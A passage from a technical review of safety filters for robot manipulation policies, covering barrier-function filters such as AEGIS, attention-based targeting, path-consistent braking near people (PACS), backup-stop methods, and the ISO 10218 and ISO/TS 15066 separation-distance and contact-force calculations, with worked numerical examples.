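The gap may therefore shrink by no more than ten times its own size per second, and not at all once it reaches zero. Long and colleagues used the same kind of condition for distances in joint space. Unlike the one in AEGIS, their condition includes a term for moving obstacles.

Many actions satisfy this condition, and AEGIS chooses the one closest to the VLA's own proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

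This is a quadratic program, meaning the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u. It takes about 0.36 ms to solve.

AEGIS assumes that a command u moves the hand at 0.2u metres per second. Suppose the gap is 1 cm and the VLA outputs u = (0.8, 0.3, 0), where the first component points straight at the obstacle. The hand would approach at 0.16 m/s, but the condition allows only 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 m/s. If the plane stays still, the closest permitted command is (0.5, 0.3, 0), which slows the hand's approach to 0.10 m/s and keeps its sideways speed at 0.06 m/s.

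One 0.05-second step later, the gap is 5 mm and the speed limit has fallen to 0.05 m/s. If the VLA keeps commanding the hand forwards, the gap halves at every step but never reaches zero. The filter also intervenes late. If no command exceeds 1, the hand approaches the obstacle at 0.2 m/s at most, so the filter doesn't slow it until the gap is under 2 cm.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle, as long as the program has identified the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The second assumption is doubtful for long objects, because discarding a fifth of the points can cut off their ends.

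### Results with and without the filter

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5, first with commands that only moved the hand and then with commands that could also turn it. They included OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, for comparison. The average number of steps includes episodes that ran out of time.

| Policy | Commands | Obstacle avoided | Task completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Move only | 15.1% | 22.8% | 323 |
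| π0.5 | Move only | 18.7% | 50.9% | 278 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | Move only | 77.9% | 68.1% | 262 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Move and turn | 11.3% | 26.2% | 314 |
| π0.5 | Move and turn | 17.1% | 57.8% | 261 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | Move and turn | 68.9% | 67.5% | 258 |

This report uses 11.3 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT's avoidance with turning, which is the average across the four groups of tasks, although the published average is 5.7 per cent.

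The filter raised the completion rate as well as the avoidance rate, partly because an obstacle that falls over can block the object the robot needs. Completion fell only on the long tasks with turning allowed, from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that, in avoiding an obstacle, the filter can move the hand to places that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as higher above the table, where the VLA may behave erratically.

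### Counting only safe successes

Avoidance and completion rates can each mislead on their own, because a robot that never moves avoids every obstacle, and one that hits obstacles may still put the bowl on the plate. Even together, the two rates don't show how often a robot does both in the same episode. AEGIS avoided obstacles in 68.9 per cent of episodes and completed the task in 67.5 per cent, so it could have done both in anywhere from 36.4 to 67.5 per cent.

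The safe-success rate closes this gap by counting the episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision. Hu and colleagues didn't report it, but Agarwal's study, *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) and *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) later re-ran AEGIS and did. Each of the three also tested its own filter, which protects more of the arm than AEGIS does.

| Study | Filter on π0.5 | Collision avoided | Task completed | Safe success |
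|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | None | 16.6% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| | AEGIS | 69.3% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 73.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| | Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| Zhen and colleagues | None | 21.3% | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| | AEGIS | 70.9% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
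| | Whole arm and held object | 97.4% | 60.1% | 59.4% |

The studies define a collision differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Zhen and colleagues, for example, counted a collision for every object that moved more than 1 cm, except those the task required the robot to touch.

In Agarwal's test, the unfiltered policy completed 60 per cent of its tasks, but three quarters of those successes involved a collision. AEGIS more than tripled the safe-success rate. Protecting the whole arm prevented many more collisions but raised the safe-success rate much less, and in Wilkinson and colleagues' test it did not raise it at all. In that test, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided collisions but failed the task rose from 19 to 39 per cent. In Zhen and colleagues' test, it rose from 20 to 38 per cent. A robot that fails two tasks in five is not much use, although near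 a person a harmless failure is much better than a collision.

Zhen and colleagues also tried keeping the gripper's ellipsoid while treating every unrelated object as an obstacle. Avoidance rose from 72.9 to 82.8 per cent, but safe success fell from 55.6 to 46.3 per cent.

None of these rates measures how hard the robot hits something. Agarwal replayed the recorded episodes and found that the unfiltered policy's collisions moved the obstacle by a median of 148 mm. With the gripper, wrist and forearm protected, the remaining collisions moved it by 33 mm.

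The simulator supplied some information that a real robot would have to work out. Wilkinson and colleagues replaced AEGIS's vision-language model with the correct obstacle labels. Zhen and colleagues specified which objects the robot was allowed to touch and told AEGIS which object was the obstacle, but they estimated positions and shapes from simulated camera and depth images. Agarwal used a vision-language model to name the obstacle and located it from simulated images. In a separate test with moving obstacles, this model caused the filter to guard the wrong object in six of 624 episodes.

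### Finding the target from the model's attention

AEGIS needs a second large model to decide what the robot should avoid. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does without one by working out what the VLA is reaching for and treating everything else as an obstacle.

VLAs contain many attention heads, small components that set how much each patch of the image contributes to the next action. Park and colleagues recorded all of π0.5's heads during four episodes and found one that concentrated strongly on the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, adds up this head's attention to each object over several recent frames and divides by the area the object covers, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The filter takes the highest-scoring object as the target. If that object's lead is too small, the filter treats every object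 as an obstacle.

Reading the attention takes only 0.8 ms because the VLA has already done most of the calculation. A segmentation model tracks the objects, and the filter updates their positions at every step. Everything except the VLA takes 49 ms, barely within the 50 ms available.

The comparison method, a stand-in for AEGIS, received the obstacle's true outline from the simulator at the start of each episode and never updated it, while KNOWS located the objects from images. The moving obstacles travelled between two points in 1.5 seconds and then stopped. The table averages the results over the four groups of tasks.

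| Filter | Collisions, fixed obstacles | Safe success, fixed obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Obstacle located once | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

KNOWS performed nearly as well as a method with better information when obstacles were fixed, and much better when they moved. The Result with moving obstacles is mainly evidence that tracking obstacles helps, and doesn't show how much the attention signal contributed.

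A filter that relies on the policy's attention is not an independent check on the policy. If the VLA mistakenly reaches for a glass instead of the bowl, the attention head may well mark the glass as the target, and the filter would then let the hand touch it. In 80 episodes of long tasks, Park and colleagues found that early attention to the correct object was usually stronger in successful episodes than in failed ones. In random pairs of one successful and one failed episode, it was stronger in the successful one 89 per cent of the time. They suggest using this attention to estimate the robot's chance of success, but the result also means that the filter's information tends to be worst when the policy is going wrong.

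### Correcting ten actions at once

AEGIS corrects only the next action, so it can't start going round an obstacle early. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects all ten actions in π0.5's plan while the model is still generating them. The method is neuro-symbolic because a neural network proposes the actions and a solver enforces an explicit rule.

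After each flow-matching step, the program adds up the planned movements to predict the hand's next ten positions. Let B_j be the clearance at position j, minus a safety margin of 1 cm. The rule is

B_j ≥ 0.1 B_(j−1)

If the hand has 5 cm to spare at one position, it must have at least 5 mm to spare at the next. When a plan breaks this rule, the solver finds the smallest change to the ten movements that satisfies it, and the network continues from the corrected plan. The rule applies to half-finished plans, as SafeDiffuser's barrier condition does in the pillar task, and the positions in those plans may mean little. But the program also corrects the plan after the final step, so the finished plan satisfies the rule if the solver succeeds.

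The method avoided the obstacle in 82.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 77.9 per cent for AEGIS, and completed 81.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 68.1 per cent. The gain was largest on long tasks, where completion rose from 43.8 to 76.8 per cent. This would be expected if letting the network adapt to each correction keeps it closer to its training data.

However, the comparison is unfair to AEGIS. English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas the AEGIS figures match results from Hu and colleagues, whose tests required AEGIS to find the obstacle in images. The new method also seems to have had more time, which can only help a robot finish. It averaged 484 steps on one task, whereas Hu and colleagues stopped such episodes at 300.

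English and colleagues don't report a safe-success rate, but their two figures imply it was at least 64.4 per cent. That is higher than the rate for AEGIS in any of the three re-runs, so the approach is promising. A test with the same time limit and camera-based obstacle positions would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Outside the gripper's ellipsoid

AEGIS, KNOWS and the method by English et al. protect only an ellipsoid around the gripper, so the forearm can still knock a bottle off the table when their safety conditions are met.

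Agarwal tested wider coverage by adding ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm. With fixed obstacles, collisions fell from 31.3 to 25.2 per cent. Giving the gripper-only version the obstacle's exact shape and position lowered them to 21.9 per cent, and combining the two changes lowered them to 14.4 per cent. Better perception therefore helped at least as much as wider coverage, although the wider coverage still left out the elbow and upper arm. On a small real arm, the filter reduced episodes in which the arm touched the obstacle from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, but completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

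Zhen and colleagues' filter, WBAG, covers every moving link and adds the held object once the gripper has closed on it. It combines the clearances h₁, h₂ and so on from each part to an obstacle into one value:

H = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂) + …)

H is never larger than the smallest clearance, so every part stays clear of obstacles as long as H is positive. With the paper's setting of β = 100 per metre, two links that are each 2 cm from an obstacle give H = 1.3 cm, which makes the filter slightly conservative.

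The full filter avoided collisions in 97.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 77.5 per cent when it ignored the held object and 68.4 per cent when it protected only the gripper and the held object. The proof behind the filter doesn't cover the moment of grasping, because the object may already be too close to its neighbour when the filter starts treating it as part of the robot.

When no permitted action satisfies every condition, the filters respond differently. KNOWS stops the arm, while WBAG relaxes the condition with a penalty. Agarwal's filter carries out the VLA's original action, so it offers no protection in these cases.

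Even the whole-arm filters don't prevent self-collision. WBAG compares parts of the robot with objects in the scene, but never with each other. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter keeps points on the arm's surface away from occupied space, and has to delete the robot from its map of that space so that the arm isn't treated as an obstacle. A correction that moves the hand away from a bottle could therefore push the arm into its own base.

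The problem is more serious for robots with two arms. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) tested six policies on five two-armed tasks, such as pouring beans into a cup, running each policy 30 times per task on a real robot. On average, the arms hit each other or a held object in 54 per cent of trials. The researchers trained a network to estimate the risk of self-collision over the next 16 actions. Their system blocks the movement when the estimate exceeds 0.85, moves the arms apart, and lets the policy resume once the estimate has fallen to 0.30.

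With this system and some further training of the policies, collisions fell to 23 per cent of trials and completed tasks rose from 45 to 61 per cent. Since some collisions remained, the learned estimate cannot replace a reliable check. The estimate can also be too cautious. In one trial it interrupted a valid attempt to remove a pen cap, which requires the grippers to come close together. A geometric checker could test the planned joint movements directly, but it would still need an estimate of the shape and position of anything the grippers hold.

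## Braking a diffusion policy beside a person

The filters in the previous section steer the hand away from an obstacle, sometimes to places that are rare in the policy's training data. Path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* introduced in November 2025, changes only the robot's speed. The arm stays on the path the policy chose and slows down or stops when a person comes too close.

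### From a chunk of actions to a timed path

Diffusion policies usually generate a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, rather than one action at a time. In the PACS experiments on a real arm, each chunk contained 16 small changes in the joint angles, and the robot carried out the first six before the policy generated a new chunk. Adding these changes one after another to the current joint angles gives a sequence of waypoints, q̂₀ to q̂_h.

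The program then calculates the fastest movement through all of them:

minimise t_h, subject to q(t_k) = q̂_k for k = 0, …, h

Here t_k is the time when the arm reaches waypoint k. Every joint must also stay within its limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The solution is the intended trajectory, which gives every joint's angle at every moment.

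Earlier filters of this kind accepted only one goal pose at a time and planned for the robot to stop there. A robot following a chunk of actions would therefore have had to stop at every waypoint or skip some.

### Where the arm and the person could be

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state a system could reach within a given time. PACS builds on a filter called SARA shield, which uses such sets for both the robot and the person. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. If the sensor has an error of up to e metres and a delay of d seconds, then t seconds from now a hand must be within

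e + 1.6(t + d)

metres of its measured position. The program encloses all these positions in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It does the same for each link of the arm along the planned movement, and adds room for the error with which the motors follow the plan. If no robot capsule overlaps a human capsule, the two can't touch during that time.

The distance required depends on how quickly the arm can stop. In the PACS experiments, the joints could turn at up to 2 rad/s, with limits of 10 rad/s² on acceleration and 400 rad/s³ on jerk. Braking from full speed within those limits takes 0.225 seconds, during which the joint turns another 0.225 rad. A gripper 80 cm from that joint travels 18 cm in this time, and a hand approaching at 1.6 m/s travels 36 cm. The arm therefore has to start braking when the hand is 54 cm away, plus an allowance for measurement error. Every 50 ms of sensor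 delay adds 8 cm. At half the speed, the arm needs only 25 cm, so it can keep working much closer to a person.

### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Up to a thousand times a second, the program joins two pieces of movement. One is the next short step along the intended trajectory, and the other is a failsafe trajectory that brings the arm to a standstill on the same path. The program then checks both against the positions the person could reach. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, explain why this protects people for as long as the robot runs:

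1. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe.
2. Before each step, the program checks that step together with a complete stop after it.
3. If the check succeeds, the robot takes the step and keeps the new stop in reserve.
4. If the check fails, the robot carries out the stop it already has in reserve, which ends at rest.

By induction, the robot always has a verified stop available. That stop stays valid because the program verified it against every movement the person could make before the arm came to rest. While the arm brakes, the program keeps searching for a safe way to speed up again, so someone who walks past quickly may cause only a brief slowdown.

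The argument assumes nothing about the policy, so it holds even if the network is badly trained. It does assume that the sensors detect the person, with errors and delays within known bounds. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system for this, and an ordinary camera can fail when something blocks its view. The argument also assumes that the arm follows its trajectory, exactly in Thumm and Althoff's version and to within a known error in PACS.

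The limit on human speed is easier to break. Thumm and Althoff set it at 2 m/s rather than 1.6 m/s. A hand moving at 3 m/s would cover 68 cm during the stop in the example above, instead of 36 cm, and could reach the arm before the arm stopped.

### Why the arm stays on its path

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a swerve. If the arm brakes instead, it stays on the path the policy generated, which is probably close to a demonstrated path.

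A stop could still confuse the policy if its inputs included the arm's velocity. Suppose the arm passes through a certain pose at half a metre per second in every demonstration and stops only at the end of the task. The policy would never have seen the arm standing still in that pose, and might respond as if the task were over. The PACS researchers therefore give the policy only camera images and joint angles, so that a paused arm looks much like a single frame of a demonstration.

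They didn't apply this principle fully in simulation, where the policy received the positions of the gripper and the objects at the last two time steps. The difference between two successive positions gives the velocity, so the simulated policy could distinguish a moving arm from a stationary one. It still performed well with the brake. In the real tests, the camera images also kept changing as the person moved, so braking kept only the robot's part of the scene familiar.

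Braking also changes the timing of a movement, and some tasks depend on timing. If Baxter slowed one of its throws, its arm would follow the same path, but the ball would land short.

### A full stop or a gentle contact

PACS can enforce either of two constraints. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) requires the arm to be at a standstill before any contact could occur. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. Both follow the same rule, which must hold at every moment:

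contact is impossible, or T_robot ≤ T_safe

T_robot is the arm's kinetic energy and T_safe is its limit. The limit is zero under SSM, while under PFL it depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that touches it, and whether the person can move away. The researchers used 0.265 J for a hand that is free to move, 0.014 J for a hand that the robot could clamp against something, and 0.001 J for the eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

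Applying the lower limit for clamping everywhere would slow the robot unnecessarily, so Thumm and colleagues' program works out where clamping is possible. A hand can be clamped only if it could touch both the robot and a fixed surface, or two links of the robot. The gap must also be narrower than the hand, and part of the robot must be moving towards the other surface. If the program rules out any of these conditions, the higher limit applies.

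Thumm and colleagues measured how much work each rule allows by recording six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulating an arm working beside them. An arm that stopped whenever anybody came within 1.17 m of its base covered 7 per cent of the path it would have covered at full speed. Stopping at the last safe moment raised this to 59 per cent, and permitting low-energy contact raised it to 93 per cent. Without the clamping test, the figure was 82 per cent. The people were recorded beside a stationary robot, so they had no reason to react to it. But the results were similar in a test with a moving arm, at 94 per cent with low-energy contact and 56 per cent with last-moment stops.

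PFL also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. The limit covers only the robot's energy. A 4.5 kg head leaning forward at 20 cm/s carries 0.09 J, 90 times the limit for the eye.

### Three simulated tasks

The researchers first tested PACS on three simulated tasks: lifting an object (Lift), moving a can (Can) and placing a square nut (Square). A ball moving around the table in fixed patterns stood in for a person. They compared PACS with a control barrier function, the kind of filter AEGIS uses, which changes the arm's direction as well as its speed. They ran each method 100 times per task. The results table gives the success rates.

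| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, gripper control | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| No filter, joint control | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| One action at a time, SSM | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| One action at a time, PFL | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, SSM | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, PFL | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

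According to the abstract, PACS outperforms barrier functions by up to 68%, which means 68 percentage points. PACS had a success rate of 0.72, compared with 0.04 for barrier functions, so it succeeded 18 times as often. The 28% gain over treating actions one at a time is also in percentage points.

Braking itself barely lowered the success rate, which was 0.70 with the same joint control and no filter. The researchers had first converted gripper movements to joint movements so that the filter could time them, and this conversion lowered average success more, from 0.91 to 0.70. The drop was mostly on the Square task, and they attribute it to small errors in the conversion.

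The barrier function's very low score shows that swerving can ruin a policy's performance, but not that it usually does. AEGIS also uses a barrier function, but it raised π0.5's completion rate on SafeLIBERO. The obstacles in that test stood still, whereas the ball here could push the arm off course repeatedly. The policy here had also learned from only 200 demonstrations per task and may have been worse at recovering.

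### Sorting, handover and feeding

The real-world tests used a Franka FR3 arm. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and the filter allowed no contact while the arm was moving. In the handover task, the robot took a block from a person's moving hand, and in the feeding task it put a fork with food into a mouth and then withdrew the fork. The filter allowed low-energy contact in these two tasks. The researchers ran each policy 30 times with the filter and 30 times without. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, did only the handover because it struggled with the other two tasks.

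| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time spent breaking the constraint, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS, the robot never broke the constraint, so every success was also safe. Without it, the robot broke the constraint at some point in every run, so the safe-success rate was zero. An arm breaks the constraint whenever it moves too fast to rule out a harmful contact, even if the person stays still and no contact occurs.

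PACS's score of zero violations mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the score uses the same condition that the filter enforces. It doesn't test whether people stay below the assumed speed. Even with no violations in 120 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent of runs.

The success rates support the claim that braking does little harm to the task, but the estimates are imprecise. PACS succeeded in 24 of 30 runs on the sorting task, which is compatible with a true success rate of 61 to 92 per cent. The advantage over swerving is clearer, because the barrier function succeeded in 43 per cent of runs on the same task, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* also plots the gripper's paths. With PACS, the gripper slowed near the person and stayed among the demonstrated paths, while the barrier function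 often pushed it well outside them.

The feeding runs in the table used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The researchers also tried the task with a real person and say the robot slowed down on approach and moved the fork carefully, but they report no counts. The energy limit for this task assumes the head can move freely. A person whose head rests against a chair can't move back, so the robot would need to use the limit for clamping.

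### What braking can't prevent

A stationary robot counts as safe under SSM even if someone walks into it. Thumm and Althoff's training simulation ended an episode whenever this happened. The energy of such a collision comes from the person, but a stationary arm can still injure someone who falls against it, particularly if the arm is holding a fork or knife. Moving out of the way might prevent the injury, but path-consistent braking does not allow it.

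Braking also does not correct a bad path. If the policy reaches for the wrong block, the robot will still take it, though at a safe speed. If a box stands in the way, a filter that tracks the box can stop the arm in front of it, but the arm will then wait until somebody moves the box or the policy generates a different path. The PACS researchers designed the method for moving objects and leave fixed or rarely moving ones to future work. Thumm and Althoff handled the table separately, by drawing a new random goal whenever the goal pose would make the arm hit the table.

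PACS does not check for self-collision. It defines a collision as an overlap between the robot and an outside object, so a chunk that drives the gripper into the robot's own base could pass the check. SARA shield compares pairs of the robot's links, but only to find places where they could clamp a person.

A self-collision check would be easier to add to PACS than to a filter that changes the arm's path. Braking changes when the arm reaches each pose but not which poses it passes through, so a geometric checker could test each intended trajectory once, before the arm starts on it, and the result would hold however often the arm slowed down. The check would need to allow for tracking error and the shape of any object in the gripper. If the trajectory failed, the robot could hold its position while the policy generated another chunk, much as Baxter's program discarded a self-colliding throw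 and drew a new one.

### A backup plan for fixed obstacles

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) also keeps a verified stop in reserve, but for stationary obstacles. The program checks the part of the plan the robot is about to carry out, then looks for a stopping movement to add to the end of that part. If it finds none, the robot uses the previous verified stop. An optimiser chooses the stopping movement and can keep it close to the policy's plan, but the arm may leave the planned path if that is the only safe way to stop.

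The check covers the movement between waypoints, where several of the methods in earlier sections left a gap. It divides the plan into short intervals of length δ. A joint that starts an interval with velocity q̇ and never accelerates faster than a can turn during it by at most

δ|q̇| + ½aδ²

A joint moving at 1 rad/s, with an acceleration limit of 5 rad/s², can turn at most 0.021 rad in 20 ms. From these ranges of joint motion, the program calculates a volume that must contain each link throughout the interval, and tests whether it touches an obstacle. The acceleration limit comes from the demonstrations plus a small allowance, so the guarantee fails if the arm accelerates harder than that.

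In a simulated task, a robot had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. Adding RAIL to a diffusion policy eliminated collisions. The success rate fell from 78 to 68 per cent, but the safe-success rate rose from 58 to 68 per cent. The policy had learned to push other objects aside, and some of those attempts could succeed without contact. Episodes took nearly twice as many steps on average, which suggests that the policy and RAIL often worked against each other. With another policy, ACT, adding RAIL lowered the safe-success rate from 62 to 58 per cent.

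RAIL seemed to work better when the robot replanned more often. Jung and colleagues trained eight versions of each policy and measured how RAIL changed the safe-success rate. For the diffusion policy, the rate rose by an average of 9 points when the robot replanned every 8 steps and by 2 points when it replanned every 16. For ACT, it rose by 2 points with replanning every 8 steps and fell by 7 with replanning every 16.

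RAIL takes about 0.42 seconds to compute each plan, and a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 67 cm in that time. PACS takes 0.2 ms for each safety check and about 5 ms to set the timing of a new chunk of actions. RAIL also has to predict what the policy will observe at the end of the current actions, which is difficult when the observations are camera images. Jung and colleagues demonstrated RAIL on a real arm moving a bottle among wine glasses, using markers to locate the objects.

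### Swerving and finding the way back

Some methods let the arm leave its path and then help the policy recover. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted an arm with proximity sensors that detect nearby objects through changes in an electric field. The sensors measured distance to within about 2 cm in a test with a metal object. With them, the arm avoided a pane of glass and an object hidden behind the robot, both of which it hit when it relied on a depth camera.

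A controller combines an acceleration towards the policy's target with one away from the obstacle, giving the second more weight as the obstacle gets closer. After a swerve, another program encodes the current camera images as a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the nearest one encoded from the demonstrations. If the distance is too large, the program guides the diffusion policy towards actions that should lead back to familiar images.

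The program predicts where actions lead using a model of how the images change. Son and colleagues trained this model partly on recordings in which an obstacle pushed the arm aside and a person brought the arm back whenever the policy couldn't continue. They then started the robot ten times from each of eight poses that such swerves produce. The policy alone completed the task in 25.0 per cent of trials. The program's guidance raised this to 63.8 per cent with a model trained on the policy's ordinary mistakes, and to 91.3 per cent with one trained on real swerves.

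These results support the PACS researchers' diagnosis that swerving takes a policy out of its training data, but they also show that the damage is largely repairable. They don't measure how often the arm avoids contact, because each trial began after the swerve. Son and colleagues illustrate avoidance with representative runs and offer no guarantee like the one for PACS. In those runs, an arm that stopped near an obstacle stayed there until time ran out. That baseline stopped at a fixed distance, so PACS might have kept moving slowly, but it could also get stuck if a person stayed in the way.

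The proximity sensors don't protect the robot from colliding with itself. They respond to the robot's own links as well as to outside objects, which would make the arm constantly try to avoid itself, so Son and colleagues trained a correction that removes the robot's contribution from the signal. The correction also keeps the controller from detecting one link approaching another, and the paper describes no separate term for self-collision.

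### Planning a new path to the goal

*LAGO Policy* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the policy's path instead of deflecting it. The diffusion policy is trained to also predict its next goal, such as the position from which it will grasp a cup. If an obstacle blocks the straight line to that goal, or the goal is far away, a planner moves the gripper there along a smooth curve around any obstacle. The policy then performs the final part of the task, starting from a position that should be similar to those in its training data.

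The researchers added unfamiliar obstacles to four real tasks and ran each method five times per task. The policy succeeded in 5 of 20 runs on its own, in 10 with a filter that made short detours, and in 18 with LAGO. In the pouring task, one of the filter's upward detours led to jerky movements, and the gripper opened by mistake and tipped over the teapot. Part of LAGO's advantage may come from giving the policy less to do, since its planner also handles long movements when nothing is in the way.

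LAGO can get past a box that would leave PACS waiting, but its protection is weaker. The planner only penalizes collisions, so it can't guarantee a clear path. It also checks only a sphere around the gripper, so the elbow could still hit the box or the robot's own body. Shi and colleagues leave whole-arm collision checks to future work.

A robot could use both methods, with LAGO planning a way around the furniture and PACS braking for people. PACS can time any sequence of joint angles from any program. But LAGO plans positions for the gripper, so its paths would first need converting to joint angles, a step that made the simulated policy perform 21 percentage points worse.

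## Standards and test evidence for robots near people

PACS protects a person only if its assumptions hold, for example that the sensors detect everybody and that the arm brakes as fast as modelled. Before a learned skill runs near people outside a laboratory, the developer has to identify such assumptions and provide evidence for each one. Safety standards describe accepted ways of doing this, and in the European Union a machinery law makes the main safety goals compulsory. The law sets no minimum share of collision-free movements for a generator, so the developer has to base the safety argument on the hazards of the particular robot and task.

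### The revised ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the latest revision took nearly eight years. Part 1 covers the robot's design, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool and the safeguards around it. Part 2 is the main part that matters for a learned skill, because the same arm is far more dangerous with a knife than with a sponge. An arm that complies with Part 1 therefore still needs much of the safety work done for its application.

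The new edition includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 document on robots that share a workspace with people. It also makes explicit the requirements for functional safety, which is the reliability of the sensors, circuits and software that protect people. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that "monitored standstill" replaced "safety-rated monitored stop" as the term for a robot that holds still with its motors powered while a safety system checks that it doesn't move.

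ISO/TS 15066 described both methods that PACS implements for robots working near people without a fence: speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

### Calculating the separation distance

The protective separation distance is the gap at which the robot must start to stop. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. S_r is the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

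Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the gripper moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The sensor and computer take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The gripper moves 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. With 0.12 m for C, 0.05 m for Z_d and 0.02 m for Z_r, the distance is

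S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 1.08 m

As with PACS, the distance depends heavily on delay and speed. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 cm, and halving the gripper's speed reduces the distance to 0.68 m.

The braking figures have to cover the worst case. An arm usually takes longer to stop when it is stretched out or carrying something heavy, and a generator may combine these conditions with a high speed that no demonstration contained. A developer can measure the stopping distance at the highest speed and load that the robot's controller permits. The result holds for any movement the generator produces, provided the generator can't override those limits.

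### Calculating the force of a contact

For power and force limiting, the developer has to show that the force and pressure of a contact stay below a threshold for each part of the body the robot could touch. ISO/TS 15066 models a brief contact as a mass striking a spring. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the impact, the peak force is

F = v√(μk)

where v is the speed at which the two approach each other and k is the stiffness of the body part. The mass μ combines the effective masses of the robot, m_R, and the body part, m_H:

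1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a free hand at 0.5 m/s. If the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the reduced mass μ is 0.52 kg and the peak force is about 99 N. A hand pinned against a table can't move away, so μ is the robot's full 4 kg and the force rises to 274 N.

Pressure depends on the shape of the object that makes contact. A force of 99 N may be tolerable when spread over 1 cm², but the tip of a screwdriver could concentrate it on a tenth of that area. A developer who tested a skill with an empty gripper would have to test it again before letting the robot pick up tools. The thresholds may also change. An ISO project on biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute.

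### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

A humanoid study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) concluded that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control. When a typical industrial arm loses power, brakes lock its joints and it stays where it is. A walking humanoid with locked joints topples if its centre of mass isn't above its feet, and if its joints have no brakes, its knees fold when the power is cut.

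The fall is quick. Take a rigid robot that is tipping over the edge of one foot, and treat its mass as a single point at a distance l from that edge. If it starts at rest at a small angle θ₀ past the balance point, its angle after t seconds is roughly

θ = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/l))

where g is 9.81 m/s². With l = 0.9 m, a robot that is 2° past the balance point will have reached about 27° one second later. A 68 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 530 J, some 2,000 times the energy that the PACS experiments allowed for contact with a free hand. Much of that energy would normally go into the floor, but a small part of it could badly injure a person in the way.

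An emergency stop for such a robot therefore has to be a controlled movement. The robot could freeze its arms while its legs keep balancing, or lower itself to the ground before the power goes off. Either way, the software that keeps it upright becomes part of the safety system.

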